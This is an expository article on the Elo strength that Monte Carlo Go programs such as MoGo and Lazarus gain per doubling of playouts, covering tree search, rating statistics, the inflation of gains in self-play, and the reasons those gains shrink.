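# Elo gained per doubling of playouts in Monte Carlo Go programs

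## Playouts, Elo and what a doubling measures

Monte Carlo Go programs choose each move by playing thousands of quick simulated games, called playouts, against themselves from the current position and using the results to compare moves. More playouts generally lead to better moves, and from 2007 on programmers tried to measure how much better. They usually measured the gain per doubling by matching two copies of a program, one running twice as many playouts per move as the other, and counting the wins. In early results, the doubled copy won about 63% of games, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 100 points on the Elo scale that chess federations use to rate players. Researchers now call computation used during play rather than training test-time compute.

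In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The full board has 19 by 19 lines, but people also play on 13 by 13 and 9 by 9. A typical full-board position offers about 250 moves, compared with about 35 in chess (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). A 9x9 position offers at most 81, and a 9x9 game lasts perhaps 50 moves, compared with 250 or more on the full board. Playouts on the small board therefore take less compute, and a thousand of them cover a far larger share of the possible continuations, so there is no reason to expect the same gain per doubling on both boards. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 (the half point prevents ties). A weaker player can also start with extra black stones, called handicap stones, at about one stone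 per rank of difference.

### How the search works

Chess programs of the 1990s looked ahead through the possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula based mainly on the count of pieces. Nobody found a formula for Go that was both fast and good. In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann tried a cruder method. For each candidate move, his program played many games to the end with random moves and averaged the results. Plaat recounts that it beat random play but not the hand-built programs of its day, and little came of the idea for ten years.

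Rémi Coulom made the breakthrough in 2006 by adding a tree of stored positions, described in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. His program starts by storing only the current position. Whenever a simulated game passes through a stored position that an earlier game visited, the program stores the next position. The tree therefore grows deepest where the simulated games go most often.

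Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) repeats one cycle until time or the playout budget runs out. The program first follows a path down the stored tree, choosing each move by a score that depends on earlier results. When the path leaves the tree, the program adds one position to the tree. From there it plays the game out to the end with random or nearly random moves. Finally, it adds one visit to every stored position along the path and credits a win to the side that won.

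The best-known selection score goes by the name UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In the version that Gelly, Hoock and colleagues (2008), in *The Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Planning*, give, each move gets

score = wins / visits + √(2 log(parent visits) / visits)

where the logarithm is the natural one and "parent visits" counts the playouts through the position in which the program is choosing. The program follows the move with the highest score. Suppose a position has had 1,000 playouts. Move A has won 330 of 600, a rate of 0.55, and its second term is 0.15, for a total of 0.70. Move B has won only 24 of 50, a rate of 0.48, but its second term is 0.53 and its total 1.01. The next playout goes to B. As B's visits pile up, its second term shrinks, and B keeps getting playouts only if it wins often enough. In practice programmers tune the weight of the second term,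 and Gelly and colleagues got their best results from a different score, which also uses the results of games in which the same move came up later on.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest win rate. A 75% win rate may be luck if it comes from three wins in four playouts, while 5,500 wins in 10,000 is a lower rate but very unlikely to be luck. A move also gets that many visits only if its score stays high throughout the search.

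Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, proved that its choice converges to the correct move as the number of playouts grows without limit. The method therefore has no ceiling short of perfect play, but since play can't get better than perfect, the gain per doubling must eventually shrink. The theorem doesn't establish how many playouts it takes before the gain starts to shrink, and only test games can show that.

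### From win rates to Elo points

The Elo system turns a win rate into a distance. If one player beats another with probability p, the gap between their ratings is

D = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Equal players have p = 0.5 and D = 0. The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of winning, so adding Elo points multiplies the odds. A program that gains 92 points at each of two successive doublings should beat its original version at odds of about 1.7 times 1.7, or 2.9 to 1, which is a win rate of 74%. This prediction relies on the Elo model's assumption that rating gaps add up, which may not hold for real programs.

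Win rates from a finite match carry sampling error, which the Elo formula magnifies when it converts them to a rating gap. An appendix to *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* (2024) shows that for a match of n games with win rate p, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is about 174 / √(n p (1 − p)) points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

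| Win rate | Elo gap | 95% error, 200 games | 95% error, 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | ±48 | ±22 |
| 63% | 92 | ±50 | ±22 |
| 75% | 191 | ±56 | ±25 |
| 90% | 382 | ±80 | ±36 |

A 200-game match that ends at 63% is compatible with a true gain of about 40 to about 140 Elo points. *Expert-Driven Genetic Algorithms for Simulating Evaluation Functions* (2017) instead computes the interval for the win rate first, then converts both ends to Elo. For the same match, that method gives 44 to 145, which is slightly asymmetric but no narrower. Halving the error takes four times as many games.

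Diminishing returns are hard to detect because a tester must compare two gains, each with its own statistical error. To distinguish a gain of 100 Elo points at one playout budget from a gain of 80 at a higher one, a tester needs about 2,500 games at each budget, and the games at the higher budget take longer.

Elo estimates are also unreliable for very uneven matches. If a program wins all 200 games, its estimated win rate is 1 and the formula returns infinity. The usual fix, which *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* also adopts, is to add half a win and half a loss to the record. The 200–0 result then becomes a gap of 1,041 points, but that figure depends more on the adjustment than on the games. For a large gap, it is safer to measure the smaller gaps between neighbouring budgets and add them up.

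### Playouts, seconds and machines

A gain reported "per doubling" may refer to doubling the playouts per move, the thinking time, or the number of machines. Gelly and colleagues, for instance, treat "doubling the computational power" and doubling the time per move as the same thing. This matters little on a single processor, but with several processors these doublings are not equivalent.

Within one program, playout counts give a consistent measure of search across hardware. Two thousand playouts per move are the same amount of search on an old laptop as on a fast server, however long each machine takes. Playout counts are harder to compare between programs. Most Go programs replace purely random moves with moves that fit small patterns of stones, which makes each playout slower but more informative, so 2,000 playouts in one program may be far more useful than 2,000 in another.

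Doubling the thinking time on a given machine roughly doubles the number of playouts, but that number also depends on the processor and on how well the programmer tuned the code. Ten seconds per move in 2007 allowed far fewer playouts than ten seconds does now. If the Elo gain per doubling shrinks as the playout count grows, a result reported only in seconds is hard to interpret, because readers can't tell which playout counts it applies to.

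Extra processors add another loss, because playouts that run at the same time cannot use one another's results. Gelly and colleagues measured this loss on 9x9 by playing their program MoGo against an earlier release. One thread (one stream of playouts) with 20 seconds per move won 62.0% of its games, and two threads with 10 seconds each won 62.9%, so nothing was lost. One thread with 40 seconds won 74.4%, but four threads with 10 seconds each won only 66.4%. The four threads were therefore 118 Elo points stronger than the earlier release, while the single thread was 185 points stronger with the same total processor time. Gelly and colleagues estimate that four threads work like a single thread about three times as fast. Interpolating between their results on the Elo scale gives closer to 2.5, and their error margins allow either figure.

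Separate computers, which share no memory, can do much worse. If every machine keeps a full copy of the tree, each must also enter the others' results. In MoGo this took about 5% of the time, which caps the speed-up at about 20 even with infinitely many machines and a perfect network. When 43 machines instead searched separately and pooled their statistics only at the end, they beat a single machine 59% of the time (±3 points), a gap of 63 Elo. Since 43 machines amount to 5.4 doublings, that is about 12 Elo per doubling of machines. When nine machines shared statistics about the current position several times a second, they beat one machine in 83.8% of games on the full board (±5.4 points), or about 90 Elo per doubling. The Elo gained per doubling of machines therefore depends as much on how the machines communicate as on the value of search.

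### Should the gain be constant at all?

In January 2007, before there was much data, subscribers to the computer-go mailing list, a forum for Go programmers, debated whether a rule from computer chess also held for Go. The rule was that every doubling of thinking time adds the same amount of strength. Don Dailey, who ran his own tests of Go programs soon after, argued that it did hold. Opponents objected that Go has around ten times as many moves to consider at every turn as chess, so the possibilities multiply much faster and a doubling should soon stop making a difference.

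Nick Apperson (2007) put the case for a constant gain into algebra. To read m moves deep in a game with b legal moves per position, a player must look at p = bᵐ positions, so m = log p / log b. Doubling the time doubles p, and the new depth is

log(2p) / log b = m + log 2 / log b

His post multiplies log 2 by log p where it should add them, an error that another subscriber caught. Doubling p adds log 2 / log b to the depth, whether p is a thousand or a billion. If strength is proportional to depth, each doubling adds a constant number of Elo points in any game, and a larger b only makes that constant smaller.

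One poster estimated how much smaller the gain is in Go by assuming that a doubling gains 100 Elo in chess and that Go has ten times the branching. Those premises give about 61 Elo per doubling in Go, rather than the 43 the poster got by dividing 100 by the natural logarithm of 10. With 35 moves for chess and 350 for Go, a doubling adds 0.195 moves of depth in chess and 0.118 in Go, and scaling 100 Elo by the ratio of these depths gives 61. With Plaat's 250 moves for Go, the result is 64. The poster's method would give a game with only twice as many moves as chess 100 / ln 2 = 144 Elo per doubling, more than chess itself. Chess programs skip many moves that provably cannot matter, but if pruning cuts the effective number of moves to its square root in both games, both logarithms halve and the ratio doesn't change.

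The starting figure of 100 was doubtful. According to another post in the thread, a chess program was about 300 Elo stronger at 3 minutes per move than at 5 seconds. That is 58 Elo for each of 5.2 doublings of thinking time, which would lower the prediction for Go to 35.

The formula probably does not fit Monte Carlo programs, though. It describes a search that examines every move at every turn. MCTS follows single paths and spends most of its playouts on a few promising moves, so the number of legal moves is a poor guide to how deep it searches. The link from depth to strength is also an assumption, as Apperson acknowledged by calling it "simply a way of defining playing strength". In chess, Ernst Heinz had already found that each extra move of depth adds less strength as the search gets deeper.

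The main doubter also had a formula, for the share of the game tree that a player can cover down to a given depth. It divides the number of positions the player can evaluate in the available time by the number of positions down to that depth. Doubling the time doubles the share at a fixed depth, but each further move of depth divides the share by the number of moves worth considering, which is far larger in Go. He conceded that this need not have anything to do with strength ratings, and the formula gives no figure for the gain per doubling. He also suggested that the gain might depend on the player. In his hypothetical example, one player gains 100 points from a first doubling, then 75, 40 and 20, while a player at another level gains 200, 150 and 90, perhaps with plateaus along the way. He meant human players and expressly excluded programs because he thought their methods differed too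 much for any general rule. Another participant raised a similar doubt about programs, suggesting that a constant gain on 9x9 might hold only over the lower range of skill and that the same program might gain less per doubling on a larger board.

Apperson thought that "until we have good data for go, we won't really know". In the imagined example, even 1,000 games at each step would leave an error of about 31 Elo points in the difference between two gains. That error is small enough to distinguish a gain of 100 from a gain of 40, but not from a gain of 75.

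## Ratings against other programs, 2007 to 2008

Don Dailey supplied some of the missing data in 2007 by matching his program, Lazarus, against GNU Go, a free program that uses hand-written rules and stored patterns instead of playouts. He kept GNU Go the same and doubled Lazarus's budget ten times, from about 1,000 playouts per move to about a million. Each budget's rating is calculated from its win rate against GNU Go, and the gain per doubling is the difference between the ratings of successive budgets.

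### Lazarus on small boards

Dailey set GNU Go's rating at 2000 and posted these results while the games were still running:

| Playouts per move (thousands) | 9x9 wins / games | 9x9 rating | 7x7 wins / games | 7x7 rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 52 | 1411 | 2 / 31 | 1377 |
| 2 | 4 / 52 | 1573 | 6 / 35 | 1661 |
| 4 | 10 / 57 | 1730 | 11 / 47 | 1762 |
| 8 | 21 / 56 | 1911 | 25 / 49 | 1910 |
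| 16 | 25 / 55 | 1968 | 23 / 43 | 2005 |
| 32 | 23 / 57 | 1932 | 27 / 47 | 2098 |
| 64 | 36 / 52 | 2140 | 26 / 42 | 2155 |
| 128 | 45 / 54 | 2278 | 29 / 44 | 2173 |
| 256 | 12 / 14 | 2309 | 27 / 38 | 2246 |
| 512 | 14 / 15 | 2444 | 41 / 49 | 2314 |
| 1,024 | 9 / 9 | 2648 | 36 / 39 | 2328 |

On 9x9, Lazarus's rating rises by 1,236 points over ten doublings, an average of 124 each. The program had played only 38 games at the top three budgets combined. It won all nine games at the largest budget, so its rating of 2648 there depends on how the rating software handles a perfect score. The average is the same without those three budgets, since the first seven doublings, up to 128,000 playouts, add 867 points.

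The gains from individual doublings are too noisy to show whether they shrink as playouts increase. Lazarus did slightly worse with 32,000 playouts than with 16,000, but each rating has an error of about 90 points, so the drop is surely noise. The first three doublings average 167 points and the next four average 92, which suggests diminishing returns, but the first average depends heavily on a single win in 52 games at the lowest budget. Two more wins there would have raised the bottom rating by well over 100 points, lowering that average.

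On 7x7 the ratings seem to flatten much more clearly, with a gain of 283 points from the first doubling and 15 from the last, but they don't match the win counts beside them, and Dailey did not explain why. In the last doubling, the record goes from 41 wins in 49 games to 36 in 39, which is a gain of 148 Elo by the usual formula. The average gain per doubling falls from 144 points over the first five doublings to 46 over the last five by the published ratings, and from 103 to 76 by the win counts. The second decline is much smaller and well within the sampling error.

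Ratings should also flatten on a small board because the program runs out of mistakes to correct, which has little to do with search. Dailey's 5x5 games show this best. Black takes all 25 points with perfect play, and Dailey set komi at 24.5, so a perfect Black wins by half a point and White can win only if Black makes a mistake. Two perfect players who share the colours equally would each score 50%, a rating gap of zero. With 1,024,000 playouts, Lazarus won all 25 of its games as Black against GNU Go and lost all 25 as White. The first doubling had raised its overall score from 6% to 28%, and the other nine together raised it from 28% to 50%, about 18 Elo each. More playouts could hardly have helped after that, since any further wins had to come from GNU Go's errors as Black.

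The same thing happened in the 7x7 games Lazarus played as Black, which were half of the total. From 32,000 playouts upward it won all 128 of them, so they could no longer show any improvement. All the later progress came from its games as White, where it went from 4 wins in 24 to 17 in 20. The 9x9 average of 124 is more useful because the larger board leaves more room for error.

Dailey and several helpers had also tested Lazarus on the full board. They made a series of versions, starting at 1,024 playouts and doubling each time, and played each version against the ones just above and below it. A version rarely lost to the one below it. The advantage seemed to shrink slightly near the top, but Dailey claimed no statistical confidence in this, and he abandoned the test because a firm answer would have taken months of computer time. A gradual decline would have matched his experience with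 other games. During the January debate, he had written under the name Don (2007) that very deep searches "taper off" gradually without the benefit ever quite stopping.

### MoGo on the full board

Sylvain Gelly, one of MoGo's programmers, used spare time on a cluster to get the full-board results that Dailey's ladder lacked. MoGo played against GNU Go 3.7.10, a release between the ones used in Dailey's two studies. It had a fixed number of playouts for the whole game. One million playouts per game took about three minutes on a dual-core desktop of the time, and averaged roughly 8,000 per move over the 125 or so moves that one side makes.

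Gelly chose one million as the starting point because MoGo then won half its games. At the larger budgets, in even games with 7.5 komi, the results were:

| Playouts per game | Games | MoGo's win rate | Elo above GNU Go | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | not listed | about 50% | 0 | |
| 2 million | 120 | 60.8% | 76 | 76 |
| 4 million | 400 | 79.3% | 233 | 156 |
| 8 million | 386 | 83.9% | 287 | 54 |

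Three doublings add 287 points, or 96 each, which Gelly summarized as about 100 Elo per doubling. The gain drops from 156 points in one doubling to 54 in the next, but this difference of 102 points has an error of about 116. Both gains are calculated from the four-million result, so if MoGo was lucky in those 400 games, the first gain is too large and the second too small. The data are consistent with either a constant gain near 100 or a moderate decline.

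Gelly also gave GNU Go handicap stones and estimated that a doubling of playouts was worth a little less than one stone. Interpolating between his win rates, the two programs would win equally often at a handicap of about 2.5 stones with two million playouts, 3.1 with four million and 3.8 with eight million. The last two doublings are worth around 0.6 stones each. Counting from the even games at one million, the average is closer to 1.3, because the first doubling jumps from zero to 2.5. That jump is probably due more to the effect of small handicaps than to search, as Gelly found that one stone and two stones often gave the same results. His estimate sits between the two figures, and about 100 games at many of the settings are too few to support a more precise one.

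Stones don't convert to Elo at a fixed rate either. When MoGo played itself at one million playouts, the side with five stones won 88% of the games, which makes a stone worth about 70 Elo. Rémi Coulom, author of the strong program Crazy Stone, later put a five-stone handicap against professionals at more than 1,000 Elo, or over 200 per stone, in an exchange with the chess programmer Shawul in *Go questions*. "One doubling, one stone" may be a fair description of MoGo against GNU Go, but it can't be applied to stronger players. Gelly called it surprising that his results disagreed with the ranks that programs held on KGS, an internet server where they play against people.

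### The 9x9 scalability study

By early February 2008, Dailey was running a much larger 9x9 experiment on computers lent by volunteers. MoGo and a second Monte Carlo program, FatMan, played in one pool at many levels, each with twice the playouts of the level below. The pool also included GNU Go, with its rating fixed at 1800 to anchor the scale. The pool had 34 players at that point, and most of the MoGo versions had played about 500 games.

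A pool of this kind uses computer time inefficiently for the strongest versions, which are the ones of most interest. On 2 February a subscriber to the mailing list calculated that a game between equal players yields one bit of information about their relative strength, while a game with a 95% favourite yields 0.29 bits. He believed that the study drew three random opponents for each player and picked the nearest in rank. If so, the strongest version would typically play an opponent about eight places below it, and the game would yield only about a sixth of a bit. Games between players two levels apart would have given the most information for the computing time.

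For this calculation he assumed that each upper level was worth 80 Elo, which he thought reasonable up to level 16 of MoGo. He also proposed adding 80 Elo to the starting rating of every new level. Another subscriber objected that levels 17 and 18 might then have started too high, which suggests that they gained less than 80 Elo.

Later accounts disagree about how many playouts the study's highest levels stood for. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, say that the study stopped at 524,288 playouts. In the forum thread *Computer are strong?!*, a Go player who posts as topazg copied MoGo's ratings from the study's results page, and another forum member gave the study's largest budget for MoGo as 8,388,608 playouts and said that FatMan's was higher.

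The copied list of ratings pairs 2469 with 6.5 seconds per move, which must be 65,536 playouts at the assumed 10,000 playouts a second. Dailey's rating for level 10 was 2470. If these are the same level, level 1 was 128 playouts, level 13 was 524,288 and level 17 was 8,388,608. The list continues to seven minutes per move, or 4.2 million playouts, so the study certainly went past 524,288. It may have reached 16.8 million, since a level 18 appears on the mailing list and topazg refers to flattening at 28 minutes per move. The starting figure of 128 is inferred, but an error there would change only the level labels, not the gain per doubling.

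With the later ratings added, MoGo's gain per doubling clearly declines. It averaged 266 Elo from level 1 to level 5, 144 from level 5 to level 10, and 82 from level 10 to level 16, where the individual steps were 111, 79, 98, 58, 78 and 66. The last average is close to the subscriber's guess of 80. A constant gain of 100 would describe this curve poorly, since the early doublings added far more than that and most of the late ones added less.

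Bourki and colleagues describe the study's curve as concave, meaning that Elo keeps rising but by less with each doubling. Kai Laskos, another participant in the exchange with Shawul, read the plots as showing that Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of doublings. On such a curve, the gain from each doubling is inversely proportional to the number of doublings so far. If the level number is used as that count, a gain of 144 Elo around level 7.5 predicts a gain of 83 around level 13, which is almost exactly what MoGo achieved. The fit is worse at the lowest levels, and the starting point of the count is arbitrary, so the logarithmic curve is probably only a convenient description.

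### Was Coulom right about self-play?

All these pool ratings may be flawed because MoGo earned many of its points against other versions of MoGo and against FatMan, which uses the same general method. Coulom maintained that such games exaggerate improvement. Later, in the exchange with Shawul, he gave the rule of thumb that a gain of N points against another Monte Carlo program is usually worth N/2 against a classical program such as GNU Go, and maybe less against humans. He had sometimes improved Crazy Stone by 100 Elo against programs and seen almost no change on KGS.

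The Elo model leaves no room for this. If a rating measures strength on a single scale, it shouldn't matter who the opponents are. Dailey could therefore test Coulom's claim by rating the same MoGo levels again from games against GNU Go alone. He played 500 games at each of the first ten levels and compared the results with the study. His post of 6 February 2008 survives in a message that McIntyre (2008), in *Is Rémi correct?*, forwarded to GNU Go's developers:

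| Level | Playouts (inferred) | Rating against GNU Go alone | Rating in the mixed pool | Pool minus GNU Go alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 1004 | 688 | −316 |
| 2 | 256 | 1281 | 1093 | −188 |
| 3 | 512 | 1534 | 1331 | −203 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 1711 | 1554 | −157 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 1814 | 1751 | −63 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 1961 | 1971 | +10 |
| 7 | 8,192 | 2016 | 2058 | +42 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 2124 | 2270 | +146 |
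| 9 | 32,768 | 2234 | 2347 | +113 |
| 10 | 65,536 | 2319 | 2470 | +151 |

Dailey noted that MoGo looked too weak in the pool at low levels and too strong at high ones. A stretched rating scale in the pool explains both mismatches. Both lists fix GNU Go at 1800, near MoGo's strength at level 5, so stretching the scale lowers ratings below that point and raises ratings above it. Over all nine doublings, MoGo's mean gain per doubling is 198 Elo in the pool and 146 against GNU Go alone. From level 5 to level 10, the corresponding gains are 144 and 101.

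Coulom was right about the direction of the effect, but it was smaller than his rule of thumb predicts. A pool point was worth about 0.7 points against GNU Go, not 0.5. Sampling error in the GNU Go games is about 14 points per doubling between levels 5 and 10, too little to explain a gap of 43. The pool also contained GNU Go and FatMan, so games between MoGo versions alone might have stretched the scale further. The stretch also varied along the scale, and there was almost none between levels 8 and 10, where MoGo gained 195 points against GNU Go and 200 in the pool.

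Dailey acknowledged a confound in the comparison, because he had set GNU Go to strength level 10 for the new games but level 8 in the study. He expected level 10 to be slightly stronger, which would have made MoGo look slightly too weak in the new list. But in the follow-up against level 8, MoGo's first three levels rated lower, at 1003, 1202 and 1507, compared with 1004, 1281 and 1534 against level 10, which suggests that level 8 was stronger. Weston Markham, another subscriber, had also found level 8 stronger than level 10 in slightly older versions. The rating differences are small relative to the error margins, and the third level had played only 186 of its planned 1,000 games.

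The difference in GNU Go settings matters less for the gain per doubling than for the ratings themselves. If one setting is 30 points stronger than the other, every MoGo rating in that column shifts by 30 points and the gaps between levels stay the same. The settings could explain part of the 151-point difference at level 10, but not the difference between gains of 144 and 101.

### When a program stops gaining on GNU Go

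On Dailey's GNU Go list, MoGo won 92% of its games at level 9, 95% at level 10 and 94% at level 11, where it had played 259 games. Its level 11 rating was 2284, slightly below its level 10 rating, whereas in the pool level 11 was rated about 110 points above level 10. The drop may be noise, because the level 11 rating has an error of 74 to 94 points, or it may be the start of a plateau.

Hideki Kato, who wrote another Monte Carlo program, reported a plateau against GNU Go in a mailing-list post that Bourki and colleagues date to October 2009. By their account, additional playouts eventually stopped improving his program's results. They give no win rates or playout counts, so we can't tell how high the plateau was or where it began.

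A plateau like this can occur even if more search still improves play in general. Magnus Persson, who wrote the program Valkyria, gave the example of a bug that makes a program resign at move 17 in 10% of its games, whatever the position. The program can then never win more than 90% of its games against an opponent without the bug, which caps its rating at 382 points above that opponent no matter how much computation it gets. Games between neighbouring versions would barely reveal the problem. If both have the bug and the stronger one would otherwise win 65% of the time, it still wins about 62%. Doublings would keep producing rating gains within the pool long after the score against GNU Go had stopped rising.

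Real programs had weaknesses somewhat like Persson's bug. Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on a capturing race, in which two groups each try to take the other's last free points first. Black had already won the race and needed to play elsewhere, which even a beginner can see. MoGo found a good move in 100% of trials with 1,000 playouts, but in only 58% with 30,000.

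## Matches between a program and its own doubled version

A tester can also match a program against a copy of itself that gets more playouts. The two sides are fairly close in strength, so most games are informative, and each match measures one gain directly. In 2006, Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues reported such matches in *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go*, using programs without a search tree. Like Brügmann's program, theirs played random games after each legal move and chose the move with the best average score.

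A version with N random games per move played 200 games on 9x9 against a version with 4N, for N from 10,000 to 640,000. The advantage of the 4N version shrank as N grew, and in the improved versions of the program it fell to a win rate of around 55%. This equals 35 Elo for two doublings, with an error of 48, so the gain at the largest N may have been zero. The games were scored without komi. If the two versions took turns as Black, Black's advantage would also have pulled the win rates towards 50%.

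A program without a tree should reach diminishing returns quickly. The random error in an average of N games is proportional to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of games halves it. Once the error is smaller than the gap between the two best moves, further games rarely change the choice. The program then plays the move that does best under random play, which may not be the best move.

Yoshimoto and colleagues also found that the gains from doubling shrank faster in better programs. One improvement gave capturing moves a 50% chance of being chosen in the random games, and another stopped sampling moves that were clearly inferior. The capturing program's winning margin over the basic one did not shrink as both were given more playouts, so more playouts didn't make up for the missing knowledge.

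### The 63% figure

In MCTS the tree lets additional playouts find better replies as well as reduce noise, and the MoGo team was much more optimistic about it. Gelly and colleagues wrote in 2008 that MoGo with doubled time wins about 63% of its games against the undoubled version, and called the method "fully scalable". They treated 63% as a known figure, which their 9x9 results against an earlier release of MoGo confirmed:

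| Seconds per move | Win rate | Elo above the earlier release | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.1% ± 1.8 | 8 | |
| 20 | 62.0% ± 2.2 | 85 | 77 |
| 40 | 74.4% ± 2.4 | 185 | 100 |

The opponent is the same in every row, so only the second row comes close to a match between a program and its doubled version. The two gains, 77 and 100 Elo, average 89 Elo, which corresponds to a win rate of 62.5%. The difference between them is well within the error. The table supports the 63% figure, but only for two doublings on a small board.

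### Thirty-two machines against one

In May 2008 Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's programmers, posted results from a cluster with a fast network, in reply to a question from Wegner (2008), in *Parallel algorithms*. He matched MoGo on 32 machines against MoGo on fewer:

| Machines on the other side | 19x19 win rate | Elo gap | 9x9 win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 515 | 72.5% | 169 |
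| 2 | 82.4% | 268 | 63.1% | 93 |
| 4 | 73.5% | 177 | 61.2% | 79 |
| 8 | 63.1% | 93 | 53.5% | 25 |
| 16 | 63.2% | 94 | 50.5% | 4 |

Going from one machine to 32 takes five doublings, so the first row gives about 103 Elo per doubling on 19x19 and 34 on 9x9. If Elo gaps add up, the first doubling on 19x19, from one machine to two, is worth 247 points and the other four average 67. On 9x9 the last doubling added nothing measurable. A later paper from the same team, by Bourki and colleagues, reported a better 9x9 result against one machine, 75.9% or 40 Elo per doubling, but still found a plateau between 8 and 16 machines.

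Communication probably explains part of the difference between the boards. The machines shared statistics only for positions that had received at least 5% of all playouts, which lie near the top of the tree. *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012) describes a rival program that also gained less from a cluster on 9x9. Its main line of play averaged 28.8 moves deep on 9x9 with four minutes per game, but only 14.7 on 19x19 with 29 minutes. More of the 9x9 search may therefore take place below the part of the tree that the machines share.

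### The revised figures of 2010

Bourki and colleagues then dropped the claim of a constant gain. They matched MoGo with 2N playouts per move against MoGo with N, which leaves communication out of the question:

| N | 9x9 win rate | Gain in Elo | 19x19 win rate | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% ± 0.1 | 156 | 90.5% ± 0.3 | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% ± 0.2 | 137 | 84.5% ± 0.3 | 295 |
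| 16,000 | 66.5% ± 0.9 | 119 | 80.2% ± 0.4 | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% ± 0.2 | 78 | 58.5% ± 1.7 | 60 |

On 9x9, the Elo gain per doubling halves over eight doublings. Interpolating between the last two rows gives a 63% win rate at roughly 96,000 playouts, or about ten seconds per move at 10,000 playouts a second. The 2008 figure was therefore about right for the thinking times it was based on, but not for others.

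The ±0.2 margin in the last 9x9 row may be a misprint for ±2.0. If the margins are standard deviations, ±0.2 implies about 59,000 games at the slowest setting, compared with about 2,700 at 16,000 playouts. Even with a margin of ±2.0, the drop from 156 to 78 Elo would be far larger than the error.

On the full board, the gain starts much higher and falls faster. It shrinks by about 11% per doubling from 1,000 to 16,000 playouts. At 256,000 playouts, MoGo won only 58.5% of its games. If the gain had kept shrinking at the earlier rate, it would still have been 151 Elo, which corresponds to a 70% win rate.

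The full-board gains also look large compared with those in Gelly's games against GNU Go, where MoGo gained 96 Elo per doubling between roughly 8,000 and 64,000 playouts per move. The self-play gains, interpolated over the same range, average about 236 Elo per doubling. The two tests used different versions of MoGo, but the ratio of the GNU Go gain to the self-play gain is 0.4, close to Coulom's rule that a gain against GNU Go is half the gain against similar programs.

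Baudiš and Gailly (2011) measured this inflation within one program, Pachi. Going from one processor core to two made Pachi 380 Elo stronger in self-play but 150 stronger against Fuego, an open-source MCTS program from the University of Alberta. On a cluster, going from 2 machines to 128 added 340 Elo in self-play and 200 against Fuego. In the slides for their conference talk on *Pachi*, they asked other researchers to "please avoid self-play experiments".

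Self-play inflation affects the size of the gains more than their trend. If self-play exaggerates every gain by about the same factor, a gain that halves in self-play also halves elsewhere. Other self-play tests show the same decline. In *Performance analysis of a 240 thread tournament level MCTS Go program*, Mirsoleimani, Plaat and colleagues (2014) matched Fuego on 9x9 against itself with half as many threads. The side with more threads won 70% of games at the lowest thread counts and 58% at 32 threads, although some of that drop comes from threads interfering with one another.

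Bourki and colleagues found that the gain per doubling also declined in Havannah, a game in which players connect stones on a hexagonal board. They tested fast playouts and slower, better-informed playouts that made the program stronger. Doubling from 50 playouts to 100 added 136 Elo with the fast playouts and 95 with the slow ones. Doubling from 5,000 to 10,000 added 36 Elo with the fast playouts and 14 with the slow ones. As in the 2006 experiments, the stronger program gained less from each doubling.

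### How much strength is left above 256,000 playouts?

Bourki and colleagues fitted no curve to their results, but their 9x9 figures are regular enough for a rough extrapolation. The gain falls from 156 Elo at 1,000 playouts to 78 at 256,000. Three simple curves pass through both points:

| How the gain falls | Added by the next eight doublings | Total left above 256,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|
| By a constant factor, about 0.92 per doubling | 467 Elo | about 930 Elo |
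| In a straight line, by about 10 Elo per doubling | 346 Elo | about 350 Elo |
| Like 1/k, where k counts doublings | 517 Elo | no ceiling |

If each gain is a constant factor r times the previous one, the remaining gains add up to a finite total of 78 / (1 − r). If the gains follow the straight line, they reach zero after eight more doublings, at about 65 million playouts. The third curve has the form 1,235 / (k + 7.9), where k is the number of doublings from 1,000 playouts. Its gains also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Laskos interpreted the 9x9 scalability study using a curve of this type, in which Elo grows with the logarithm of the number of doublings.

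The two middle measurements, 137 and 119 Elo, favour the straight line, which predicts 137 and 117. The constant factor predicts 131 and 110, and the 1/k curve predicts 125 and 104. But the straight line can't continue indefinitely, because it would soon predict that additional playouts make the program weaker. A good fit up to 256,000 playouts is therefore weak evidence about what happens at 65 million. All three totals are in self-play Elo and would probably be smaller against other opponents.

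### Why the gain shrinks

One cause of the shrinking gains is that MCTS judges a move by the average of its playouts. Suppose a move has won 60% of a million playouts when the search finds a strong reply, after which the move wins only 30%. Its average takes another 500,000 playouts to drop below a rival move's 50%. If the search finds the reply after ten million playouts, the correction takes another five million. Either way, it takes about 0.6 of a doubling, so this delay alone wouldn't make the gains shrink. But when the reply lies several moves deep, the average at each level above it has to fall in turn, and the delays multiply. As a program gets stronger, more of its remaining errors probably involve these deeper replies.

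Another cause is that playouts can be wrong in a systematic way. More playouts reduce random error but leave such a bias in place. Capturing races, which Go players call semeai, are the best-documented case. Besides the race that Black had already won, Bourki and colleagues tested MoGo on one that Black had to continue. They also added a tactical solver, a routine that works out who wins the race, in two ways. "Expertise" credits extra wins to the moves that the solver recommends. "Conditioning" discards every playout whose result contradicts the solver and plays it again. The table gives the share of good moves:

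| Version | Race to continue, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 1,000 playouts | Race already won, 30,000 playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGo | 32% | 100% | 58% |
| With expertise | 79% | 95% | 51% |
| With conditioning | 24% | 93% | 0% |
| With both | 84% | 93% | 54% |

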